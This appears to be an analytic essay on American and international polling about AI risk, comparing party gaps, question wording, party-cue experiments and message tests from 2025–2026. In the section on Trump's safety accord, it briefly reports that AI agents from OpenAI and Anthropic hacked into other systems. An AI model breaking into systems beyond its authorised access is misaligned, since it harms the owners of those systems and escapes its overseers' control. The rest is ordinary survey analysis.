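The choice of cut-point clearly affects the party gap only in Politico's question, where the gap appears at the lower cut-point and disappears at the higher one. This is the opposite of the hypothetical example above, so counting only strong answers doesn't always reveal a party gap that including mild ones would hide. Readers need the full set of answers because the gap can appear at any point on the scale.

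Something else must therefore explain most of the difference between YouGov's 24-point gap and Wisconsin's 1-point gap. Timing is a good candidate, because Eom and colleagues surveyed their 2,519 adults on October 7–16, 2025, 11 months before the YouGov poll. YouGov found that worry about extinction rose much more among liberals than among conservatives, which would fit a gap that opened between the two surveys.

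Wording may matter too. Before answering, people in the Wisconsin survey read a description of AI that mentioned self-driving cars, photo apps that recognize faces and apps that recommend movies, as well as medical research, the military and law enforcement. People thinking of a movie app have less reason to think of politics than people who spent September reading about a slowdown.

The samples also differed. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,401 registered voters, while the Wisconsin survey also included unregistered people, who tend to be less attached to a party. In YouGov's list of tables, a question about confidence in Trump's handling of AI comes eighth, followed by dozens of questions about politicians, wars and the coming elections. If the tables follow the order of the questionnaire, voters had been thinking about politics for some time before they reached the questions about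 AI's risks. No pollster has published results for both wordings from one sample, so it isn't possible to say how much each of these differences contributed.

The Wisconsin result is still good evidence that the parties saw similar risks in late 2025, and not merely a sign that the survey was too blunt to detect partisanship. The same respondents did split by party on money. When Eom and colleagues asked about federal funding for AI research, 54.3% of Democrats and 44.6% of Republicans supported it. The parties also agreed on the technology's benefits, with 75.5% of Democrats and 75.6% of Republicans expecting AI to be at least somewhat beneficial for society. (The survey's written summary gives 84.2% for Republicans, but this looks like a slip, since it doesn't match the table and repeats the Republican figure for risk.)

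Age divided these respondents more than party did. Among people aged 18–25, 57.4% chose one of the top two risk answers, compared with 44.1% of those 65 and older. But in YouGov's spring 2026 poll, age made almost no difference to worry about extinction. This is another sign that general worry and fear of catastrophe have different sources.

Well before September, polls that asked whether people like AI found a gap between the parties. NBC News polled 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, and found that 26% viewed AI favorably and 46% negatively. In the same poll, 57% thought AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite, according to The Washington Times (2026). Republicans split evenly, with 33% positive about AI and 33% negative. Independents were 26% positive and 48% negative, and Democrats 20% positive and 56% negative, according to NBC's article,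 reposted by The Greek Courier (2026). In April, Fox News (2026) also listed Democrats (61% unfavorable) and independents (64%) among the groups most negative about AI.

NBC's poll found a 23-point gap between the parties in negative views of AI. About a month later, YouGov found a gap of only 4 points on extinction. The 19-point difference exceeds the sampling error of roughly 13 points, so the parties probably differed more over liking AI than over whether it might kill everyone. People can dislike AI because of electricity bills, student cheating, or the billionaires who sell it, and some of these complaints are more common on the left. Age may add to NBC's gap, since voters aged 18–34 had the most negative views in its poll and young Americans lean Democratic.

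### Speed, pauses and safety

AP-NORC's September poll found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans chose "too fast", a gap of 22 points.

Republicans gave this answer much more often in May than in September. YouGov (2026) found on May 9–11 that 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a party gap of 9 points. Three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question and found 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans, a gap of 5 points. Democrats were at about the same level in May as in September, so the wider gap in September comes almost entirely from lower Republican figures.

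Many Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer. The difference between the May and September gaps is probably too large to be chance, and AP-NORC's practice of counting leaners should, if anything, have made its gap smaller. But the surveys came from different organizations, and different answer options can easily change a poll's results. Only 1% or 2% told YouGov that AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% for AP-NORC. No one can be confident that Republicans' views changed until the same organization repeats its own question.

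Including "not sure" among the answers can change a poll's headline figure. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% weren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Leaving out the unsure respondents raises "too quickly" to 75%, slightly above the 71% in a May YouGov poll where nobody was unsure. The answer options could therefore account for the whole increase from 63% to 71%, so these figures don't by themselves show that alarm grew in the spring.

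Offering a middle option changes how people answer questions about what AI companies should do. Politico's poll asked people to choose between pausing, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing, because more advanced AI could bring large benefits. Overall, 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Harris voters favored a pause by 58% to 28%, and Trump voters by 44% to 40%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. When the only choices are to pause or continue, many people who want a slowdown have to pick one, and party loyalty or optimism about the technology may decide which.

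The parties differed less when a pollster asked about safety in general. In an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, 80% of Democrats, 73% of Republicans and 77% of independents prioritized safety in AI, while 10%, 18% and 10%, respectively, prioritized innovation. The 7-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is within the margin of error of about 8 points.

The results sheet for this poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), names no sponsor or polling firm. Its layout closely resembles that of AIPI (2026), a results sheet from the pro-regulation AI Policy Institute. This suggests that AIPI may have commissioned the poll but doesn't prove it, because unrelated clients can use the same pollster or software. The sponsor matters because an advocacy group can choose which questions to ask and which results to release.

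Even so, the main result doesn't seem to depend on a friendly sample. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% said safety was more important than staying at the forefront of AI innovation and 14% said the reverse, as International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports. The question's wording is a bigger weakness, because hardly anyone opposes "safety", and a voter who prioritizes it might mean protection from scams, safe self-driving cars or the survival of humanity.

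The parties differ again when pollsters mention specific goals or ask about government action. AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider it highly important to grow the economy and compete with countries such as China, while Democrats put more weight on limiting environmental harm. But most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, the parties were 22 points apart on whether the government has done too little to regulate AI.

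### Questions that name Trump

The likely-voter poll also asked whether people approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Among Democrats, 86% disapproved, compared with 18% of Republicans and 50% of independents. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was therefore 68 points on Trump, compared with 7 points on safety. The same people answered both questions in the same short questionnaire, so differences in date, sampling or weighting can't explain this.

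Nearly three-quarters of Republicans prioritized safety over innovation, even though they had already been asked two questions about Trump, one on his performance as president and one on AI. This suggests that merely thinking about Trump doesn't make Republicans less worried about AI. Question order is therefore also less likely to explain most of YouGov's 24-point gap, although "very serious" responses may be easier to influence than a choice between safety and innovation.

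Among Republicans, 77% approved of President Trump's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 42% weren't sure about his handling of AI, while hardly any were unsure about his overall performance. Many Republicans seem not to know what his AI policy is, or not to have decided whether they like it.

Some Republicans also thought Trump's priorities in AI differed from their own. When the poll asked what Trump prioritizes, 42% of Republicans answered innovation, 28% answered safety and 30% weren't sure. But 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves. Because 73% and 42% add up to 115%, at least 15% of Republicans must have put safety first while believing that Trump put innovation first.

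In AP-NORC's poll, 67% of all adults disapproved of Trump on AI, compared with 52% in the poll of likely voters. Here too, the answer options probably matter more than the difference between the samples. In the likely-voter poll, 29% weren't sure, and 73% of those who gave an opinion disapproved. Rothschild (2026) reports in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* that voters in a New York Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI, so disapproval of Trump doesn't necessarily mean trust in his opponents.

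### How much the issue matters to voters

AI was a top-two issue for only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll, and the share was lower in two other polls. In June, Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%. Puck (2026) published results for the same question in July, and AI's total was again 4%. Cost of living was a top-two issue for 46% in June and 45% in July. The environment and climate change also ranked above AI, with 6% both times.

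The Argument's figures suggest that voters who thought AI would probably end humanity were not much more likely than others to name it as a top issue. About 2% of all voters both considered extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. If the two answers were unrelated, the share would have been 1.6%, which is 6% of the 27% who considered extinction likely. Roughly 7% of that group put AI in their top two, compared with 5% or 6% of other voters. The published percentages are too rounded to show whether even this small difference is real.

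Voters may have sensible reasons for this. Rent is a more immediate concern than extinction, and they may not think that a vote will affect the risk of extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he added, in remarks that Fortune printed. Some of the 27% may also have just picked the answer that matched their general mood about AI, without believing that extinction is likely in any sense that would affect their behavior.

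Low salience may not last. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* gave little sign of how badly the decision would hurt Republicans in the 2022 elections. Opinion collapsed only after the ruling. All three salience figures also predate September's warnings. At the end of that month, 71% said they preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). But respondents give up nothing by stating that preference in a survey, and they could still vote for someone else because of prices or immigration.

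Salience also affects how much weight a party gap deserves. People who rarely think about an issue have little reason to learn their party's position on it, as the 42% of Republicans with no opinion on Trump's AI policy suggest. Both agreement and disagreement between the parties on such an issue may therefore be shallow and easily changed.

### Which questions divide the parties

The table orders the main results by the size of the gap and gives a rough margin of error for each gap. These margins are calculated as for Politico's poll, unless the pollster published margins or group sizes. The Politico rows compare Harris voters with Trump voters.

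| Answer | Sample and date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Rough margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | Likely voters, September 15–16 | 86% | 18% | +68 | 7 |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov) | Registered voters, September 18–21 | 53% | 29% | +24 | 7 |
| Negative view of AI (NBC News) | Registered voters, February 27–March 3 | 56% | 33% | +23 | 9 |
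| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | Adults, September 24–28 | About three-quarters | About half | +22 | 6 |
| Pause AI development (Politico) | Adults, September 13–15 | 58% | 44% | +14 | 6 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | Adults, September 13–15 | 70% | 60% | +10 | 6 |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | Likely voters, September 15–16 | 80% | 73% | +7 | 8 |
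| AI is risky for society, top two answers (Eom and colleagues) | Adults, October 2025 | 48.7% | 47.0% | +2 | 6 |
| Worried about humans losing control of powerful AI (Narrative Strategies) | Registered voters, June | 44% | 50% | −6 | 8 |

The last three gaps are within sampling error. They come from questions about safety, risk to society and human control, which people can answer without taking a political side. The gaps between 14 and 24 points mostly come from questions about whether AI is good or should slow down. By September, those questions were obviously political, because Trump had publicly resisted a slowdown, citing competition with China. A Republican can tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without disagreeing with the president, but calling for a pause is harder to reconcile with supporting him.

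Timing is another possible explanation, since two of the three smallest gaps were measured before September, but it can't explain everything. NBC found a wide gap in early March, and in mid-September the gap on safety was still small enough to be chance. YouGov's "very serious" question is harder to explain either way, because it is about danger, not policy, yet it divided the parties as much as any question that didn't name a politician.

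On questions about catastrophe itself, the party differences in these polls range from 6 points more concern among Republicans to 10 points more among Harris voters. YouGov found a wider gap of 17 points between liberals and conservatives, as one would expect when comparing people by ideology. Democrats may well have become more worried about extinction than Republicans by September 2026, but 6 in 10 Trump voters also saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

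## Party leaders' positions on AI risk, and experiments on whether voters follow them

The 6 in 10 Trump voters who saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity disagreed with Trump. On September 14, 2026, he published a burst of posts calling AI risk a hoax and asking why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026).

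A party cue is a signal from a party or its leaders about what its supporters should think. If cues determine what Americans believe about AI, many of those Trump voters should come to agree with him, while Democrats who hear the same posts should move the other way. But people can only follow a clear cue, and neither party sent one in 2025 or 2026.

### Trump's accord and the divisions within each party

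Two weeks after the hoax posts, Trump signed a safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and doesn't slow AI development. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies also agreed to work to keep their AI tools from hacking into other systems (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*). OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other systems. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

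Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "a form of protection". Republicans who trust him on AI therefore heard in a single month that the danger is a hoax and that the country needs protection. AP-NORC found that about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, but it finished its September interviews the day before the signing, so their answers can't reflect the second message.

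Other Republican politicians disagreed about AI's risks. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they take the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes others who dismissed the warnings as a money grab by AI companies. The administration was also quietly splitting over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026).

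In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the most restrictive proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The magazine Reason reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law, and by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Democrats as a whole have no agreed position. Rothschild says they talk up the urgency of the issue but are "all over the map".

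### Votes and bills on overriding state AI laws

Congress's longest fight over AI has been about preemption, or whether federal law should stop states from making their own rules. In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's main budget bill. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* notes that every Democrat and all but one Republican opposed the moratorium.

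Much of the resistance came from Republicans. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was one of the first lawmakers to demand that Congress kill the proposal, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Seventeen Republican governors told congressional leaders in a letter that they supported "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance" but could not accept losing the power to protect their citizens. Tech Brew (2025) describes a growing rift between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies, though business-friendly Republicans were still more likely than Democrats to oppose regulation.

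In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote probably exaggerates how much the parties agreed, because Republican leaders tried to revive the moratorium that November. They failed again, and Trump then signed an executive order telling his advisers to propose a national framework with minimal burdens on AI companies.

In 2026, the proposals became harder to sort by party. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that combined an override with two measures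 safety advocates want: a legal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models. Someone who fears extinction could reasonably support the Senate draft and oppose the 2025 moratorium, even though both would override state laws.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). But in late September only one, a fairly weak measure on electricity costs, had a plausible chance of passing before the midterm elections, according to *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026).

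Most local officials surveyed in 2022 and 2023 supported government oversight of AI. Democrats supported it more strongly and consistently, but Republicans moved to majority support between the two surveys. Neither party yet had a well-known position on AI, so party leaders are unlikely to have caused the shift.

Democratic and Republican politicians differ most clearly over how much the federal government should regulate AI. Republicans disagree among themselves about whether the danger is real and whether the federal government should override the states.

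### Campaign money

In 2025, people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political action committee. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it a combined $25 million, according to The Straits Times. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that supporters of the industry have also created several super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, to help candidates inclined to avoid regulating AI.

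On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates in both parties who favor AI safeguards. (Public First Action is not the polling firm Public First.) AI companies are thus funding both sides of the dispute over regulation.

### Which party voters trust on AI

Voters are divided almost evenly over which party would handle AI better. In the New York Times/Siena poll released on September 15, 2026, 42% trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Democrats led by 7 points on both the economy and immigration, and by 8 on the cost of living.

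In April, Fox News had found the opposite, with Democrats ahead 51% to 46%. Independents preferred Democrats 54% to 46%, and 13% of Republicans said Democrats would do better.

The Fox and Times/Siena polls are not good evidence that either party gained. The Democratic lead moved by 7 points between them, but the margin of error on that change is about 9 points if the Times/Siena lead has a margin similar to the Fox lead's, which is about 6 points. The polls also seem to have treated undecided voters differently, since 97% of Fox's respondents picked a party and only 82% did in the Times/Siena poll.

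Voter groups in the Times/Siena poll differed much more than the national total suggests. Rothschild reports that Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45–64 but trailed by 32 among those aged 18–29. They led by 14 among men and trailed by 6 among women. Young voters lean Democratic on most issues, so their answers may reflect their views of the parties more than their views of AI.

Many Republican voters wanted more AI regulation than Trump was offering. On June 2, 2026, he signed an executive order that relied on AI developers' voluntary cooperation. Weeks later, a poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 64% of Republicans, 76% of Democrats and 63% of independents would support a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*. The institute favors regulation, but a May news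 poll also found that Trump voters were wary of letting the industry develop AI without safeguards, though they were more optimistic about the technology than Harris voters. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said in *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) that Republican voters were mostly "not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome".

### How Republican voters react to candidates who back an override

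The Institute for Family Studies, a research group that has campaigned against preemption, tried to find out whether Republican politicians could lose votes over the issue. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people across the country, with a focus on Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan.

Each respondent read about one hypothetical candidate for the 2026 elections. The experiment randomly assigned the candidate's party, Democratic or Republican, and one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harms to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that supply data centers. Respondents then said whether what they had read made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

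Supporting liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral on preemption, but in the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican-aligned voters reacted very negatively to Republican candidates who supported it. In the states where Trump did worst, Republicans favored such candidates.

Because the positions were assigned at random, a difference in reactions to two positions is evidence that the position mattered. The comparison between red and blue states is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to states, and voters in Louisiana differ from Republicans in California in many ways. The groups are also smaller. Each of the six combinations of party and position has about 1,030 people, but dividing those by the respondent's politics and three types of state leaves about 170 per group on average. The blue-state groups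 were probably smaller still, because five of the six states that the survey concentrated on are red. Toscano and Stone also advise treating what people say about changing their vote skeptically.

Still, the results are some evidence against the idea that Republican voters adopt whatever their leaders want. Trump and Republican leaders in Congress had pushed for preemption for months, yet Republicans in the states most loyal to Trump liked it least. Party cues could still be strong if many of these voters didn't know Trump's position, which was not included in the description of the candidate.

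The same survey asked people to react to quotations about AI without the speakers' names, so they had to judge the words. Forty-four percent agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against "the working man". Thirty-five percent agreed and 21% disagreed with a call by Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to remove red tape and help American companies win. Toscano and Stone could have tested the effect of party cues by showing the names to a randomly chosen half of the respondents.

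### How a party-cue experiment works

In such an experiment, everyone reads about the same policy, but only some people learn where a party or leader stands on it. For example, researchers might ask 2,000 people whether they support a pause in advanced AI development, after telling a random half that President Trump opposes it. Because the halves are chosen at random, any difference in their support beyond sampling error comes from being told Trump's position.

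To find the effect on polarization, the researchers compare party gaps:

$$\text{effect on the gap} = (D_{\text{cue}} - R_{\text{cue}}) - (D_{\text{no cue}} - R_{\text{no cue}})$$

Here $D$ and $R$ are the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who support the pause. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support it without the cue, and 74% and 50% support it with the cue. The cue has then widened the gap between the parties by 14 points, from 10 to 24.

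These experiments need large samples. With 500 respondents in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the effect is about 9 points. Reducing it to 5 points requires about 1,540 respondents per group, or more than 6,000 in total.

Political scientists have run many of these experiments on other issues. Ma and Miles (2025) ran two on trade, varying the parties' positions on a hypothetical American free trade agreement. People supported the agreement significantly less if they read that their own party opposed it or that the other party supported it. They were also more likely to look for further information, so they weren't simply following party positions without thinking.

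If voters respond to party leaders in the same way on AI, Republicans should turn against a pause when they learn that Trump opposes it or that Sanders supports it. Trump's enthusiasm for AI should also make Democrats like it less. That would fit the change in liberals' views since 2023, but other explanations fit it too.

Party cues don't always have this much influence. Chong and Mullinix (2019) found that on many issues, people respond to the content of a policy at least as much as to its sponsor. Parties have the most influence when a policy is unfamiliar or hard to place on the left or right, and less when voters know its consequences. AI policy is unfamiliar to most people, so cues could strongly affect their views on duties of care and preemption. People already know that extinction would be bad, but they might still rely on a party to judge whether it could happen.

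### What experiments have tested on AI

There seem to be no published experiments on how a party's endorsement changes Americans' worry about AI catastrophe. The closest studies test something slightly different.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), some participants read about Democratic candidates using AI deceptively and others read about Republican candidates doing so. This can show whether people excuse their own party, but learning that a party has misused AI is different from learning its position on AI policy. In one group of 1,477 participants, who rated the Republican Party far above the Democratic Party, about 41% agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately. Some had probably just read about AI deception, so the figure may be higher than it would be in an ordinary poll.

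Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment, recording their plans before they collected data from 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They wanted to know why AI had not become a strongly polarizing issue as of March 2026, and examined what people know about AI and automation and what they believe about the economic effects.

In a repeated survey, Republicans' average support for AI development rose above Democrats' in December 2024 and stayed higher, according to *Support for AI Development* (2024). Republicans had won the presidency and both houses of Congress the month before. The survey's author suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party controls the government. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but this is only one election, and much else happened in AI that winter.

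Democrats could think AI is more dangerous under Trump without any cue from their party's politicians, simply because they don't trust the administration to manage it. Even in June 2025, when Pew Research Center found the parties equally concerned about AI in daily life, they differed widely in how much they trusted the United States to regulate it. If the gap in worry depends on which party controls the government, it should shrink or reverse under a Democratic president.

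### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

Critics argue that warnings about extinction distract the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If this were true, a party that adopted one of these concerns might abandon the other. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people.

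The experiments took place in February, May and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Hoes and Gilardi balanced the samples for gender and ideology.

Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that style wouldn't affect the results. All groups then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was within ten years, and how large the impact would be, although not every study included all three ratings.

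The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed people's ratings. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% level three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted P values correct for this.

| Rating | Study and scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
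| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

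The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect was 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 7% of the range, which is small but respectable for five headlines. On the 10-point scale, the effect was only about 3% of the range and could be due to chance.

Only one result suggests that extinction warnings distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The larger third study didn't reproduce this. Its unadjusted results imply the true effect was probably between −0.2 and +0.4 points. The ranges for the other two 10-point ratings of immediate harms also rule out drops of more than about 0.2. If extinction warnings do distract people, the effect on any one reader must be tiny.

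Participants in every group also thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harm than of ending humanity, and much more likely to cause it. Yet they rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is strange. Perhaps they had already discounted the impact of something they didn't expect to happen, or perhaps they used the top of the scale for anything bad.

The experiments can't show how extinction warnings affect government attention or research funding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a ministry or foundation could neglect present harms because of these warnings even if no individual reader does. But the result means that the public can grow more afraid of extinction without becoming less concerned about jobs or privacy.

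### Which warnings people say would make them act

On October 20–21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans to learn which would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. Each message appeared about 3,500 times. A score of zero means people picked a message as most compelling about as often as they picked it as least compelling.

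Jobs scored highest, children also did very well, and existential risk had the lowest average. The paper's abstract says existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18–24.

The method only compares messages with one another, so it can't show whether any of them works. Suppose 2% of people would sign a petition without any message, 9% after a message about extinction and 12% after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it more than quadrupled the number of signatures. Trippenbach and colleagues call existential risk "ineffective", but a ranking can only show that it was less effective than other messages.

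Three messages are also too few to judge a theme reliably. The mental health average was low largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the average was about zero. Different wording might also have made the existential risk messages more effective.

The weapons theme received middling scores and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Extinction messages did poorly, but an AI-assisted weapon that killed a great many people would also be an AI catastrophe, so Trump voters were responding to one kind of catastrophe. A politician who talked about terrorists using AI might produce a different party gap from one who talked about machines escaping control.

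Trippenbach and colleagues say extinction warnings are weak because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers unlike any they have experienced. These are reasonable guesses, but the test didn't distinguish between them. It also took place 11 months before the warnings and hacking incidents of September 2026, and those events may have made the danger seem less abstract.

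### Party cues, or events and expert warnings?

Both message experiments measured people's reactions within minutes, so they can show that a message sways people and in which direction. But polarization takes years, and other events can influence opinion in that time.

The effect may fade. Hoes and Gilardi excluded anyone who had taken part in an earlier study and reported no later interviews, so their results don't show whether the extra worry lasted a week. Outside experiments, most people also never see any particular message. If a Trump statement lowers worry by 10 points among Republicans who read it, but only 30% of Republicans read it, worry across the party falls by 3 points. People who do see the statement may hear a reply from the other side the same day.

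Experiments can also underestimate a cue's effect. If most Republicans already know that Trump calls AI risk a hoax, telling half of the Republicans in a study again will do little, even if the original statement had a large effect. A message that raises worry equally in both parties doesn't widen the gap between them. The effects that Hoes and Gilardi report combine liberals and conservatives, so they don't show whether the two groups responded differently.

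The main alternative to party cues as an explanation is that people reacted to events and to warnings from experts. This better explains how opinion changed from March 2025 to spring 2026. Trump promoted AI throughout that period, yet worry about extinction rose by 13 points among Republicans, almost exactly as much as among Democrats. New AI systems and alarming news had reached people in both parties.

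Party leaders' cues better explain the gap between Republicans and Democrats in September 2026. YouGov found a 24-point difference on whether AI's risks are very serious, in interviews that began four days after Trump's hoax posts. But the parties had already differed about as much in March on whether they liked AI, and right after the posts most Republicans still put safety ahead of innovation. Republicans may have followed Trump on how serious the danger is while still preferring safety, or the YouGov gap may have little to do with his posts.

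Expert warnings can also carry party cues. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", and when Amodei asks for a slowdown, Republicans may see him as an opponent of the president rather than as someone who builds AI. Democrats may find his warning more credible for the same reason. If so, a warning that reaches everyone could still widen the party gap.

Researchers could test this by showing people the same warning about losing control of AI and randomly attributing it to Amodei, Hawley or an unnamed scientist. They could also interview the same Republicans before and after Trump changes his message, as he partly did with the September accord, to see whether their views change with his outside an experiment.

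## Multinational surveys of hope and worry about AI

Worry about AI differs much more between countries than between American parties. In 2025, 50% of Americans and 16% of South Koreans told Pew Research Center that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. That 34-point gap is wider than any gap between Republicans and Democrats in the September 2026 polls, except the gap on Trump.

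Almost all of the large multinational surveys measure general feelings about AI rather than fear of catastrophe. They can show where people are hopeful or worried, and whether the worry is mainly Western.

### Gallup's separate questions about each feeling

Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, is polling people in more than 140 countries about AI in 2026, and it released results for the first 37 countries in September. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of the 37. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026).

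Gallup first tried asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. In *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, Lau and Nugroho describe trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain. Many of them wouldn't choose. An Indian woman said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man called ChatGPT his 15th employee, but he also worried about jobs in his country and said, "This thing is gonna kill us". Gallup dropped the question and instead asks people to say yes or no to each feeling, such as happy, sad or worried.

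When people are asked about each feeling separately, a country can be unusually worried and still mostly positive. If 70% of people feel happy about AI and 50% feel worried, positive feelings are well ahead even though half the country is worried. Several Western countries seem to fit this pattern. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry, but none is among the three countries where negative feelings lead.

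Diego-Rosell also said that worrying about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon". This is overstated, because two of the three countries where feelings are mostly negative are Egypt and Palestine, and he had not yet seen results from Germany or France. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) makes the more defensible claim that people in Western countries express high levels of worry. Language may matter too, since English is an official language in five of the six countries he listed, all but the Netherlands.

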